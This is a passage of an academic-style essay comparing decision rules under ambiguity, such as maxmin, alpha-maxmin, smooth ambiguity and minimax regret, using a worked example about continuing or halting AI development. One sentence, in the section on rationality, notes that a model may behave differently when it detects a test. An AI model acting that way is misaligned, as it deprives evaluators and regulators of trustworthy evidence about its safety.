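Most of the conditions correspond to ones that Savage imposed, such as a consistent ranking of all the options. Gilboa and Schmeidler weaken the independence condition, which is the counterpart of the sure-thing principle in this setting. In its standard form, the condition requires that if you prefer *f* to *g*, you should also prefer a coin toss between *f* and *h* to a coin toss between *g* and *h*, whatever *h* is. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when *h* gives the same result in every state.

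Their reason is that mixing bets can hedge against ambiguity. If you toss a coin to decide whether to bet on red or black from Ellsberg's urn, whose proportions are unknown, you have a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains. The chance of winning either bet alone is unknown, so someone who dislikes ambiguity may value the mixture more than either bet, which the standard condition rules out. Mixing a bet with a constant option provides no such hedge, so the condition still applies to those mixtures.

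They also add a condition called uncertainty aversion, under which a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either one. A person meets all the conditions exactly when she follows the rule, ranking options as if she had a utility function and a set of probability distributions and judged each option by its lowest expected utility across that set.

A government cannot avoid the choice between continuing and halting by hedging, because halting gives 0 in both states. Tossing a coin between them would give a worst-case expected utility of −3.25, which is better than continuing but worse than halting.

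The theorem derives a set of probabilities from the chooser's preferences but, like Savage's, does not show that the evidence supports them. The set also combines what a chooser believes with how much she dislikes not knowing, which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005) want to separate in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*. Suppose one minister continues because her range stops at 8%, and another halts because hers stops at 15%. The second may have seen worse evidence, or she may be more cautious about the same evidence. If we instead require the set to contain only the probabilities that the evidence allows, then everyone who uses the rule has the same extreme attitude and cares only about the worst probability.

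### Giving the worst case only some weight

Ellsberg's own rule was milder than maxmin expected utility. He noticed that many people accept somewhat worse odds to avoid ambiguity. They still prefer the known urn when it contains 49 winning balls and 51 losing ones, but they switch to the unknown urn when the known odds become bad enough.

In his rule, the chooser takes the expected utility at her best estimate and the lowest expected utility in the range, then averages them. The weight on the best estimate is her confidence in it, ρ, a number between 0 and 1. For the AI example, continuing is worth

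4.5ρ − 6.5(1 − ρ) = 11ρ − 6.5.

The chooser halts if their confidence, ρ, is below about 0.59. Continuing is worth 1.75 when ρ is 3/4 and −3.75 when ρ is 1/4.

Ellsberg imagined a defender of Savage objecting that this counts the worst case twice, because the best estimate already includes the chance that things will go badly. Ellsberg's chooser replies that she would act on her estimate if she were betting pennies, but when the stakes are high she also wants to know how much she could reasonably expect to lose. This may answer the objection if her 5% estimate leaves out some of her doubts about the evidence. If the estimate already reflects all of them, the defender is right that she has no further fact to add, and her reply expresses a preference for options whose value does not depend much on the estimate.

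The economist Leonid Hurwicz had proposed a different weighted average, one that uses only an option's best and worst outcomes. If we apply it directly to the AI table, with weight α on the worst outcome, continuing is worth 10 − 110α. The weight plays the same role as a probability of catastrophe, and the rule recommends halting once α is above 9.1%.

The version now called alpha-maxmin averages the best and worst expected utilities in the range. In the running example these are 9.45 and −6.5, so continuing is worth

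α × (−6.5) + (1 − α) × 9.45 = 9.45 − 15.95α,

which falls below 0 when α is greater than about 0.592. A chooser who gives the best and worst cases equal weight gets 1.475 and continues. With α at 1, the rule is maxmin expected utility.

In *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis*, the legal scholar Daniel Farber (2022) recommends alpha-maxmin to regulators. American agencies have to set out the costs and benefits of major regulations. The official guidance, almost twenty years old when Farber reviewed it, told them to describe several scenarios when they could not assign probabilities, but it gave little help with what to do next. Farber calls maximin "a blunt tool", especially where precaution is expensive or gives up large opportunities. Under alpha-maxmin, officials only have to decide which best and worst cases are plausible enough to consider, and how optimistic or pessimistic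 to be in balancing the two.

Farber likes that the rule also guards against missing a benefit. If success were worth 15 instead of 10, continuing would be worth about 14.4 in the best case and −2.25 in the worst, and the rule would halt only if α was above about 0.87. Maxmin expected utility would still halt, because it depends only on the worst case, which is still negative. He also mentions a variant that adds the better-understood middle of the range. With success worth 10 again and equal weights on 9.45, 4.5 and −6.5, continuing is worth about 2.5.

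He argues that the arithmetic is simple enough for legislators and journalists to check, and that it leaves the value judgement to officials instead of hiding it in a technical model. That is true of α, but the other two questions are harder because someone must still decide when a case is plausible enough to count. In the study that Lohn cites, the sceptics' figure was 0.1% and the concerned participants' was 25%. If officials used these as the ends of the range, continuing would be worth 9.89 at best and −17.5 at worst, and they would halt if α was above 0.36. An official with α at 0.5 would therefore halt with this range, but would continue with the narrower one.

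### The smooth model

Since alpha-maxmin uses only the ends of the range, it gives the same result whether the chooser thinks 15% is barely possible or the most likely figure. Klibanoff and colleagues let her assign a weight to each probability. Their example is a manager who hears different estimates from several experts and has a view on how much to trust each one.

The calculation has three steps. The chooser works out the option's expected utility under each probability. She passes each result through a function φ, which expresses her attitude to ambiguity. Then she averages the results, using the weights μ that she gives to the probabilities:

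*V*(*f*) = E_μ[φ(E_P[*u*(*f*)])].

If φ is a straight line, only the average probability matters, and the rule is the same as expected utility. If φ bends downwards, so that a fall in expected utility counts for more than an equal rise, the chooser is averse to ambiguity. She is more cautious when she doesn't know which probability is right than when she faces a gamble with known odds.

Suppose a minister gives a weight of 0.69 to a 0.5% probability of catastrophe and 0.31 to a 15% probability. The average is 5%, the same as the best estimate in the running example, so the expected utility of continuing is again either 9.45 or −6.5.

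For φ, Klibanoff and colleagues single out an exponential function, φ(*x*) = −*e*^(−*ax*)/*a*, where a higher coefficient *a* means stronger aversion. Halting gives φ(0) = −1/*a*. The minister therefore continues as long as

0.69*e*^(−9.45*a*) + 0.31*e*^(6.5*a*) < 1.

When *a* is 0.1, the left side is 0.268 + 0.594 = 0.862, so she continues. When *a* is 0.2, the left side is 0.104 + 1.137 = 1.241, so she halts. The two sides are equal when *a* is about 0.153. The next table gives the certain utility she would consider as good as continuing.

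| Aversion coefficient *a* | Value of continuing |
|---|---|
| 0 (expected utility) | 4.5 |
| 0.05 | 3.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 |
| 0.153 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −1.1 |
| 1 | −5.3 |
| no upper limit (maxmin expected utility) | −6.5 |

As *a* grows, the value approaches −6.5. Klibanoff and colleagues accordingly describe maxmin expected utility with a fixed set of probabilities as the extreme case of their model, where ambiguity aversion is infinite.

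A coefficient of 0.153 is hard to interpret without an example. Suppose an option has an expected utility of +10 if one expert is right and some negative number if another is, and the two are equally likely to be right. A minister who is neutral towards ambiguity accepts the option as long as the negative number is no worse than −10, while a minister with a coefficient of 0.153 accepts it only if the number is no worse than about −3.8. The coefficient depends on the scale of the utilities, so if we multiplied every utility in the AI table by ten, the switch to halting would come at 0.0153.

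The spread of the estimates matters as well as their average. If the minister gave equal weight to 4% and 6%, continuing would have an expected utility of 5.6 or 3.4, and she would continue however averse to ambiguity she was. The smooth model can recommend a halt only if she gives some weight to a probability above 9.1%.

The weights are also the model's main difficulty. Farber points out that a decision maker under true uncertainty may be unable to assign weights to the competing probability distributions, so he thinks the model suits cases where we know every candidate distribution and only doubt which is right. Someone who accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's case against assigning a probability to extinction has just as much reason to reject the weights of 0.69 and 0.31.

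Klibanoff and colleagues derive the weights partly from preferences over bets on which probability is correct, but nobody could ever settle such a bet about AI. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, provide a foundation that starts from preferences over ordinary options instead. They also study a special case where the chooser believes that data could eventually reveal the true probabilities. That belief is reasonable for an urn that people can draw from repeatedly, but not for human extinction, which could happen only once.

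### When the model itself may be wrong

All these rules assume that the right probability is in the chooser's set. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent studied a different problem, in which the chooser has one best model and suspects that it is wrong in ways she cannot list.

She imagines an opponent who changes the model's probabilities to make her option look as bad as possible. Moving away from the model carries a penalty, which is a number θ multiplied by the relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. She uses a high θ, which penalizes distortions heavily, if she trusts the model, and a low θ if she distrusts it.

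In the AI example, the model is the best estimate, a 5% probability of catastrophe. If θ is 200, the opponent raises that probability to 8.4%, and continuing is worth 2.8, including the penalty. If θ is 50, he raises it to 32%, and continuing is worth −6.9. The chooser switches to halting when θ drops below about 93. The probability can be as high as 32%, far outside the running example's range, because the penalty discourages large distortions without forbidding them. Maxmin expected utility instead imposes no penalty inside the range and an infinite one outside it.

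Economists have used this approach in climate policy to estimate how much higher the carbon price should be because climate models may be wrong. Farber describes a similar idea from William Nordhaus, who pioneered economic models of climate change. Nordhaus wants an insurance premium against tipping points, including undiscovered ones, but admits that it is difficult to work out how large the premium should be. *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments* (Hansen and Miao, 2018) combines distrust of the models with aversion to ambiguity about which of them is right.

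A common way to set θ is to consider only distortions that would be hard to detect in the available data. Climate scientists can use long temperature records to rule out some distortions. There is no record of AI catastrophes, so the same test would rule out very few, and the choice of θ would again depend on how cautious the chooser wants to be.

### Is AI a prime case for maximin?

Tokson thinks AI is a prime example of a technology that calls for maximin. He says many scholars of regulation believe precaution may be justified when a new technology is uncertain and creates a nontrivial risk of catastrophe. He argues that AI meets both conditions, so governments should regulate it now.

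This is less than a halt. Tokson's example of a good first step was SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models. But strict maximin doesn't support such a measure. Suppose safety rules reduce utility by 1 unit and halve the probability of catastrophe. Catastrophe is still possible, so the worst outcome is −101 with the rules and −100 without them. Maximin therefore ranks halting first, doing nothing second, and the safety rules last.

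Maxmin expected utility suits Tokson's purpose much better. At the upper end of the range, the safety rules would reduce the probability of catastrophe from 15% to 7.5%, and continuing under them would be worth 10 − 8.25 − 1 = 0.75, which is better than either halting or continuing without them. The result depends on the invented figures for the safety rules' cost and effectiveness, but under a decision rule that uses probabilities, making a catastrophe less likely can at least raise an option's value.

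Tokson's requirement of a nontrivial risk depends on probabilities, whereas maximin treats a 10% risk the same as a one-in-a-billion risk. He also accepts that regulation might be unjustified if policymakers estimate that the benefits it would prevent outweigh the harms, a comparison that a maximin chooser would not make. His position is therefore closer to maxmin expected utility, or to alpha-maxmin with a high weight on the worst case, than to maximin, the rule he names. The philosopher John Rawls allowed maximin only under special conditions. Farber reports that Sunstein, a leading critic of the precautionary principle, has come to accept maximin for some catastrophic risks, with limits on its use.

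### Is ambiguity aversion rational?

A government could follow any of these rules consistently and still be making a mistake. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that the choices people commonly make in Ellsberg's examples are errors, and that economists should not rebuild decision theory to accommodate those choices.

They take their test of rationality from later work by Gilboa and Schmeidler. A choice is rational if the person does not regret it after someone explains the decision to her without giving her new information. People often judge an event less likely than a narrower event that is part of it, and they are embarrassed when they see why that is impossible. Many of Ellsberg's respondents felt no such embarrassment. Al-Najjar and Weinstein reply that the respondents had seen only a single choice. They think people would change their minds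 if they saw what the same preferences lead to over a series of choices, such as letting money already spent affect their decisions and avoiding free information.

They also object to calling a set of probabilities a belief. In economics, a person's beliefs are the part of her thinking that changes when, and only when, she learns new facts. They argue that the sets in models of ambiguity either change for other reasons or lead her to reverse her plans.

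Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain the bets on the urns as a habit carried over from everyday life. A stranger who offers you a bet with hidden odds may have arranged those odds against you, so refusing is sensible. They think avoiding unknown odds is a mistake in the experiments, because no opponent can change the contents of the urn.

This explanation fits AI less well than it fits urns. A developer that wants to release a model may choose which test results to publish, and the model may behave differently when it detects a test. The odds are then open to manipulation, which is when Al-Najjar and Weinstein consider caution reasonable. But they would not need a new decision rule to justify that caution. A government that suspects it has seen only favourable evidence can raise its estimate of the probability of catastrophe, and under expected utility it will halt if the estimate exceeds 9.1%.

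Farber also replies that ambiguity aversion may be irrational in a laboratory, where subjects know what the possibilities are, but that the real world is different. There, two models with completely different implications are a sign that we do not understand the situation, and the truth may differ from both. It is as if the urn might also contain green balls, or the experimenter might not pay. In the AI case, disagreement among forecasters would suggest that their whole range of estimates could be wrong. That is a good reason to distrust the 5%, but the error could be in either direction. This doubt supports giving extra weight to the bad direction only if an unforeseen harm would matter more than an unforeseen benefit.

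Ellsberg claimed only that he saw no obvious reason to believe that people who avoid ambiguity do worse in the long run, not that they do better. Whether they do better depends on how accurate their estimates are. Suppose that governments face many choices like the one in the running example, always with a best estimate of 5%. If the true probabilities also average 5%, halting loses 4.5 per choice on average. If they average 10%, halting gains 1 per choice on average. For ordinary regulations, governments could look back and see which was the case. They cannot do that for choices that might end in extinction, so they have no record showing whether ambiguity aversion leads to better results for such choices.

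Klibanoff and colleagues accept that the case for violating P2 is debatable. They claim only that many people would, after thinking about it, consider the violation justified when they are unsure which probability applies. Al-Najjar and Weinstein concede in their 2009 *Rejoinder* to critics that the Bayesian method does not explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how people should form them. If that is right, a minister who follows expected utility has no better support for her 5% than a cautious colleague has for the range from 0.5% to 15%.

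Al-Najjar and Weinstein criticize only models that keep a complete ranking of options, relax the sure-thing principle, and treat the dislike of ambiguity as a matter of taste. They leave out Savage's minimax regret and the economist Truman Bewley's theory, in which the chooser may be unable to rank some options.

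## What does minimising regret recommend?

Worst-case rules judge an option by its worst possible outcome, whether or not another option would have done better. Savage objected to this in a 1951 review of Wald's book. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) recounts that he thought it too pessimistic to consider only the worst states, and that he proposed another rule that needs no probabilities.

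### Savage's rule

The regret of an option in a state is the utility of the best option in that state minus the utility of the option itself. Despite the name, it measures lost utility and has nothing to do with how anyone feels. Minimax regret tells the chooser to find the largest regret that each option could bring, and to take the option for which this figure is smallest:

choose *f* to minimise max over *s* of [max over *g* of *u*(*g*, *s*) − *u*(*f*, *s*)].

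In the AI table, continuing is best if AI would go well, so a government that halts falls short by 10. If AI would end in catastrophe, halting is best, and a government that continues falls short by 100.

| | Regret if AI would go well | Regret if AI would end in catastrophe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Halt | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Minimax regret recommends halting, as maximin does, but it also takes the possible gain into account. With two options and two states, it compares the possible gain from continuing with the possible loss, and here the loss is larger. If success were worth 10,000 instead of 10, halting would risk a regret of 10,000, and minimax regret would recommend continuing while maximin would still recommend halting. Comparing gain and loss in this way is the same as giving each state a probability of one half. With the original payoffs, minimax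 regret therefore recommends halting even if everyone agrees that catastrophe has a one-in-a-billion chance.

Under maximin, a state in which the choice barely matters can also determine the recommendation. Suppose we add a state in which another country's AI causes a disaster whatever the government does, and utility is −200 if it continued and −201 if it halted. Maximin now recommends continuing, because its worst outcome is one unit better. Minimax regret's recommendation doesn't change, because halting has a regret of only 1 in the new state. Anderson and Zachary (2022), who study infrastructure planning in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, regard this as a main attraction of regret. They also tested both rules on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, where costs ranged from 0 to 1. Choosing by the worst cost led to an average cost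 of 0.343, and choosing by regret to 0.329. The advantage is small and might be different if the scenarios were not equally likely.

Manski has argued for minimax regret in public policy for many years. In *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019), he describes an option's largest regret as its greatest distance from the best choice, so the rule picks the option for which that distance is smallest. He also values the rule because it treats the two mistakes a planner can make evenly. Medical trials usually allow a 5% chance of adopting a new treatment that is no better than the old one, and a 10% to 20% chance of missing one that is better. Manski sees no reason for a doctor who cares about patients to accept that imbalance, which also ignores how much harm each mistake does. Narayanan and Kapoor's burden of proof similarly favours continuing. Minimax regret has no default, and it counts a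 mistaken halt against halting by exactly the loss it causes.

### Regret over a range of probabilities

The state-based rule ignores the evidence that puts the probability of catastrophe between 0.5% and 15%. A chooser can use this evidence by treating the probability itself as the unknown. Dominitz and Manski note that econometricians commonly do this, treating each state as a different probability distribution. Regret is then the difference in expected utility between the chosen option and the one that would be best given the true probability. *Regret-based budgeted decision rules under severe uncertainty* (2024) describes minimising the largest possible regret as a natural choice for someone who has to pick a single option.

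If the true probability is 15%, halting is better, and continuing falls short by 6.5. If it is 0.5%, continuing is better, and halting falls short by 9.45. Neither option has a larger regret at any probability in between. This range-based rule therefore recommends continuing, which has the smaller maximum regret. Maxmin expected utility recommends halting on the same numbers because it depends only on each option's worst expected utility, which is −6.5 for continuing.

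A short proof shows what the rule is doing. Write *t* for the halting threshold, *G*/(*G* + *L*), and let the probability range run from *l* to *h*, with *t* somewhere inside it. The expected utility of continuing is

*G* − (*G* + *L*)*p* = (*G* + *L*)(*t* − *p*).

When *p* is below *t*, continuing is better, and halting has a regret of (*G* + *L*)(*t* − *p*). This is largest at the bottom of the range, where it equals (*G* + *L*)(*t* − *l*). When *p* is above *t*, halting is better, and the regret of continuing is largest at the top of the range, where it equals (*G* + *L*)(*h* − *t*). The rule recommends continuing if

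*h* − *t* < *t* − *l*, which means (*l* + *h*)/2 < *t*.

An expected-utility maximiser who used the midpoint of the range as their probability would follow the same condition. In the running example, the midpoint is 7.75%, below the 9.1% threshold, and continuing has an expected utility of 1.475 at that probability. Alpha-maxmin with equal weights on the best and worst cases gives continuing the same value. If the range is 0% to 100%, the midpoint is 50%, and the range-based rule gives the same answer as the state-based one.

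The same pattern appears in *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024), where Manski studies a choice between a policy whose value is known and a new one whose value lies in an interval that always contains the known value. Maximin therefore selects the known policy whatever the evidence, while minimax regret selects the policy that a Bayesian would choose if they expected the new one to be worth the midpoint of the interval. In the AI table, halting is the option with a known value, although it is not really the status quo.

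A critic can ask what the government gains from the rule if it ends up acting as if the probability were 7.75%. The government doesn't have to claim that 7.75% is a credible estimate, but its decision now depends on the two ends of the range, which may be the hardest numbers to defend, and not on the best estimate of 5%. If the upper end rose from 15% to 18%, the midpoint would pass the threshold and the rule would recommend halting, even if nobody's best estimate had changed. The rule favours continuing if the range is the middle half of the AI experts' forecasts in the 2022 tournament, which has a midpoint of 6.1%. It favours halting if the range runs from the sceptics' 0.1% to the concerned participants' 25% in Lohn's example, which has a midpoint of 12.6%.

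The value of halting may be uncertain too. Manski gives a more general rule for two options whose values each lie in an interval. If any combination of values is possible, the rule amounts to choosing the option whose interval has the higher midpoint. Suppose that halting could be worth anything from −7, if rivals take over, to +12, if the pause leads to much safer AI. The midpoint is 2.5 for halting and 1.475 for continuing, so minimax regret recommends halting. Maxmin expected utility recommends continuing, because the lowest value is −6.5 for continuing and −7 for halting. Which rule favours halting more therefore depends on the numbers.

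### What should the government compare itself with?

A third way to calculate regret reverses the result on the running numbers. In *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, Halpern and Leung (2018) describe a rule called minimax expected regret. The chooser works out each option's regret in each state, as Savage did, averages it using each probability in the range, and chooses the option whose highest average is lowest. Continuing has an average regret of 100*p*, which reaches 15 at the top of the range. Halting has an average regret of 10(1 − *p*), which reaches only 9.95 at the bottom, so the rule recommends halting.

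With a single known probability, minimax expected regret and the range-based rule both agree with expected utility. Over a range of probabilities they can disagree, because the range-based rule compares the government with someone who knows the true probability but not the outcome, while minimax expected regret compares it with someone who knows the outcome. At a probability of 15%, halting is the best bet available, but it still has an average regret of 8.5 under minimax expected regret, because AI would most likely have gone well. Continuing has an average regret of 15. The range-based rule subtracts the unavoidable 8.5, so the regret of continuing becomes 15 − 8.5 = 6.5.

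The choice between the two rules depends on what someone with better knowledge could have known. For a bet on Ellsberg's urn, that is the proportion of red balls, since nobody could know which ball will come out. For AI, it is less clear what could be known. If the outcome depends on accidents and political decisions that have not happened yet, a probability may be the most that anyone could know. But if facts about how advanced systems work already settle whether people can control them, then someone with better knowledge would know the answer, and a "true probability" of 7% would not describe any fact. The range-based rule is easier to defend in the first case, and minimax expected regret is easier to defend in the second. A government that does not know which case it is in has no obvious way to choose between a rule that recommends continuing and one that recommends halting.

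Halpern and Leung's own proposal keeps the average regrets but gives each probability a weight between 0 and 1, according to how seriously the chooser takes it. The chooser multiplies the average regret at each probability by its weight, then compares the highest weighted regret for each option and picks the option with the lower one. Suppose a minister considers only the two ends of the range and gives the 0.5% end a weight of 1. The highest weighted regret for halting is 9.95. For continuing, it is 15 times the weight on the 15% end, so the minister continues if that weight is below about 0.66. This answers the complaint that a barely credible extreme can determine the choice, but it adds weights that someone has to justify.

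### Continuing at part scale

So far the government could only continue or halt. If it can do some of each, minimax regret usually recommends a mixture. Manski (2009) considered a planner who can give one treatment to part of a population and another to the rest. Giving everyone the same treatment avoids one kind of mistake but risks making the other on everybody, while a mixture allows both mistakes on a smaller scale.

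Suppose that AI development can run at any fraction *x* of its full scale, and that both the gain from success and the loss from catastrophe shrink in proportion. At a probability of 15%, the regret is 6.5*x*. At 0.5%, it is 9.45(1 − *x*). The larger of the two is as small as possible when they are equal:

6.5*x* = 9.45(1 − *x*), so *x* = 9.45/15.95, or about 59%.

The largest regret is then about 3.85, well below the 6.5 from continuing in full and the 9.45 from halting. Under the state-based rule, the same calculation gives a scale of 1/11, or 9.1%, which is the halting threshold again. This scale reduces the largest regret only from 10 to 9.1. Maximin would still choose a complete halt.

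*Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) states the general result that when a planner does not know which of two options is better, the choice that minimises the largest regret is a mixture of both. Mathematically, the mixture can be a split, as when a doctor gives 59% of patients one treatment and the rest another, or it can be a lottery. A government that continued with a probability of 59% and otherwise halted would have a largest expected regret of 3.85 before the draw. But after the draw it would be either continuing or halting in full, so it would not have spread its risk as the doctor does.

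The calculation for patients assumes that one person's treatment does not affect anyone else's health. Manski lists this as a condition of the simple case, and an AI catastrophe could easily violate it. If 59% of laboratories continue and one of them builds a system that people cannot control, the other 41% are no safer. Suppose that the probability and size of a catastrophe are the same at any scale above zero, while the benefits shrink with scale. At 59% of full scale and a probability of 15%, the expected utility is 0.85 × 5.9 − 0.15 × 100, or about −10. The mixture then has a larger maximum regret than either continuing in full or halting completely, because it carries the full risk of catastrophe but provides only 59% of the benefits.

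The danger might instead come only from systems above a certain size. Staying just below that size could then keep much of the benefit and avoid the catastrophe, and a proportional cut would be the wrong policy for the opposite reason. The 59% figure depends on assuming that harm is proportional to activity. That may be reasonable for many ordinary harms from AI, but there is little reason to believe it for extinction, so the arithmetic alone cannot justify limits or a slower pace.

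### How an option that nobody chooses can change the decision

Regret depends on the best available option, so adding an option can change the regret of all the others. Suppose the government learns that it could also run a reckless programme, which drops all safety work and is worth +120 if AI would go well and −300 if it would end in catastrophe. The state-based regrets become:

| | Regret if AI would go well | Regret if AI would end in catastrophe | Largest regret |
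|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 110 | 100 | 110 |
| Halt | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Reckless programme | 0 | 300 | 300 |

Adding the reckless programme to the list changes the rule's recommendation from halting to continuing, even though the rule rejects the programme by a wide margin and the payoffs of halting and continuing stay the same. Halpern and Leung produce a similar reversal in an example about a delivery robot that has dropped some cupcakes. They add an option with twice the gains and losses of carrying on.

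The programme is irrelevant only to someone who ignores probabilities. Its expected utility is 120 − 420*p*, which exceeds that of both other options for every *p* from 0.5% to 15%, so expected utility, maxmin expected utility and the range-based rule would all choose it. This result comes more from the invented payoffs than from anything about recklessness, but it means that the example counts only against the state-based rule.

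The range-based rule has the same defect, as a different option shows. Suppose the government could halt and also build defences against AI from abroad. Compared with halting alone, the defences lose 2 if AI would go well and gain 38 if it would end in catastrophe, so their expected utility is 40*p* − 2. At a probability of 15% this is 4, which raises the regret of continuing from 6.5 to 10.5. Halting alone still has a largest regret of 9.45. Halting with the defences has a largest regret of 11.25, because at 0.5% it is worth −1.8 and continuing is worth 9.45. Adding this option therefore changes the rule's recommendation from continuing to halting without the defences.

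No single probability could lead an expected-utility maximiser to that choice. Below 8% she would continue, and above 8% she would halt and build the defences. Minimax regret therefore agrees with expected utility at the midpoint when there are two options, but can disagree when there are three. Anderson and Zachary give another example, with three scenarios, in which minimax regret recommends an option that would not be best under any probabilities.

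Removing an option, like adding one, can change how minimax regret ranks the others. In *Choice Structures in Games* (2023), a player whose probability for an opponent's move can be anything from 25% to 100% minimises regret and finds three of her four actions equally good. When one of the three is no longer available, she strictly prefers one of the remaining two to the other. Maxmin expected utility never produces such a change, because the value it gives an option does not depend on what else is available. Minimax regret can even produce a cycle when the chooser compares options two at a time. Anderson and Zachary construct a case in which *y* beats *x*, *z* beats *y*, and *x* beats *z*.

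### Does the defect matter?

The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954 and considered it very serious. In his example, a chooser prefers one of four strategies, but switches to another when a third, unwanted strategy becomes unavailable. He felt that under a reasonable rule, an undesirable strategy should not influence the choice among the rest. This condition is known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

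Manski replies in *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge* (2008) that Chernoff only reported a feeling, and did not show that minimax regret leads to worse results. A farmer deciding what to plant wants a good profit from the crops he can grow this year. What he would have planted from a different list does not affect that profit, so Manski sees no reason for him to care whether the two choices are consistent. In his view, any rule is rational if it never picks an option that another option is certain to match or improve on, and respects any probabilities the chooser knows. Expected utility, minimax regret and other rules all pass this test.

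The reply also suggests a more sympathetic reading of the AI example. If the reckless programme is really available, halting gives up a possible 120 and not just 10, which is relevant to a planner who cares about missed opportunities. But most ministers would say that they were never going to run such a programme, so its payoff should not count as something they lost. They can exclude that payoff by leaving the programme off the list of options, though the rule includes no criterion for when they may do so.

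The economist Jörg Stoye has worked out which conditions minimax regret does satisfy. As Anderson and Zachary explain, his axioms replace Chernoff's condition with two weaker ones. First, if no option's outcome depends on the scenario, adding a new option cannot change the decision unless the chooser selects it. Second, the same holds if, in every scenario, some existing option is at least as good as the new one. A half-size version of continuing, worth +5 or −50, is therefore harmless, because an existing option does better in each scenario. The second condition does not apply to the reckless programme, which would be the best option if AI went well, so adding that programme can still change the decision. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) builds on Stoye's axioms and keeps the second condition.

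Halpern and Leung show that minimax regret satisfies the full independence condition, provided that the chooser mixes every option on the list with the same third option. For maxmin expected utility, Gilboa and Schmeidler had to restrict that condition to mixing with constant options. Minimax regret also gives the same answer however the analyst divides up the states, because copying a state cannot change the largest regret. Gustafsson proves that any rule with this property must fail some other requirement. Minimax regret fails because adding a third option can change how it ranks two others.

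Manski's farmer has a fixed list of crops, but a government deciding about AI must draw up its own list of options, often from proposals by people who care about the result. Anderson and Zachary prove that any option that is strictly the best in at least one scenario can become the minimax-regret choice if someone adds another option with suitable payoffs. In the AI table, continuing and halting are each strictly the best in at least one scenario. A laboratory that wants to continue could therefore publicise a spectacular and dangerous plan, and a campaigner for a halt could propose expensive defences, even if neither expected the government to accept the proposal.

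This is a practical worry in British electricity planning, where National Grid uses minimax regret to decide each year which projects to start. Planners like the rule because its procedure is clear and looks fair to the firms involved. But Anderson and Zachary show that a project's approval can depend on whether another project is on the list, even if that other project is not built.

They suggest measuring regret against the median option in each scenario instead of the best one, which makes the result less sensitive to extreme proposals. In the AI example, however, the median version still recommends halting when there are only two options and continuing when the reckless programme is added. They also prove that no adjustment of this general kind can fully solve the problem for ordinary regret. The proof covers rules that use only the options' regrets, never improve an option's rank when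 its regrets grow, and respond smoothly to small changes. If there are at least three options, any such rule that meets Chernoff's condition is equivalent to minimising expected cost under some fixed set of probabilities. A government that adopted minimax regret because it could not defend a probability of catastrophe would have to rely on one again if it switched to such a rule.

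## What follows if probabilities are left imprecise?

Maxmin expected utility and minimax regret both turn a range of probabilities into a single recommendation, but some philosophers and statisticians think a range cannot always support one. They argue that someone with thin evidence should hold a set of probabilities instead of one number, and accept that the set may not rank her options. This is the theory of imprecise probability, whose best-known defenders include the philosopher Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley.

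### Preferring an option only when every probability agrees

*Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley 2002, first circulated in 1986) drops Savage's requirement that the chooser can rank any two options. The chooser prefers one option to another only if its expected utility is higher under every probability in her set. In the running example, continuing is worth 9.45 if the probability of catastrophe is 0.5% and −6.5 if it is 15%, while halting is worth 0 in both cases, so a government with this range of probabilities prefers neither.

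Having no preference is different from being indifferent. If the government were indifferent, any small bonus for continuing would make it prefer to continue. But a bonus of 1 in both states only raises the two values to 10.45 and −5.5, so continuing is still better at some probabilities and worse at others. The bonus would have to exceed 6.5 for continuing to be better at every probability.

Gilboa and Schmeidler keep the complete ranking and weaken the independence condition. Bewley instead keeps independence and drops the requirement that the ranking be complete. He proves that a person who meets his remaining conditions prefers options in this unanimous way. Part of his motivation is how people disagree. Suppose two ministers have the same aims and information, but one wants to halt and the other to continue. If both maximise expected utility, they must disagree about the probability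 of catastrophe, and should be willing to bet on it. Yet colleagues who disagree about a joint decision rarely offer each other bets. In Bewley's theory, two people bet on an event only if one person's lowest probability for it is above the other's highest. The ministers can therefore share the range from 0.5% to 15%, and so not bet, but still choose differently.

The philosopher Adam Elga has argued, from choices made in sequence, that rational belief needs sharp probabilities after all, which Chandler disputes.

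### Which options are permitted?

A chooser with no preference still has to act, and a rule can at least identify the options she may choose. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) compares several such rules. Levi's rule, E-admissibility, permits an option if it is best under at least one probability in the set. Walley's rule, maximality, permits an option unless some other option has a higher expected utility under every probability in the set. Interval dominance rejects an option if its highest expected utility across the set is below another option's lowest.

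In the running example, all three rules permit both halting and continuing. Continuing is better at a probability of 5% and halting is better at 12%, so both are E-admissible. Neither is better at every probability, so both are maximal. The expected utility of continuing ranges from −6.5 to 9.45, which includes halting's expected utility of 0, so interval dominance rejects neither.

If the range of probabilities contains the threshold, break-even analysis gives no answer, whereas under these rules either choice is reasonable. If the whole range lies on one side of the threshold, these rules permit only the option that break-even analysis would favor.

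E-admissibility and maximality always agree when there are two options, but they can disagree when there are more. Suppose the government could also run AI development at half scale, which would halve both the gain and the loss, but supervision would reduce the payoff by 1. Or it could continue at full scale and build emergency stockpiles, which would reduce the payoff by 2 if AI goes well and raise it by 5 if AI ends in catastrophe.

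| Option | Utility if AI would go well | Utility in catastrophe | Range of expected utility | E-admissible | Maximal | Survives interval dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10 | −100 | −6.5 to 9.45 | yes | yes | yes |
| Halt | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| Half scale | 4 | −51 | −4.25 to 3.73 | no | yes | yes |
| Continue with stockpiles | 8 | −95 | −7.45 to 7.49 | no | no | yes |

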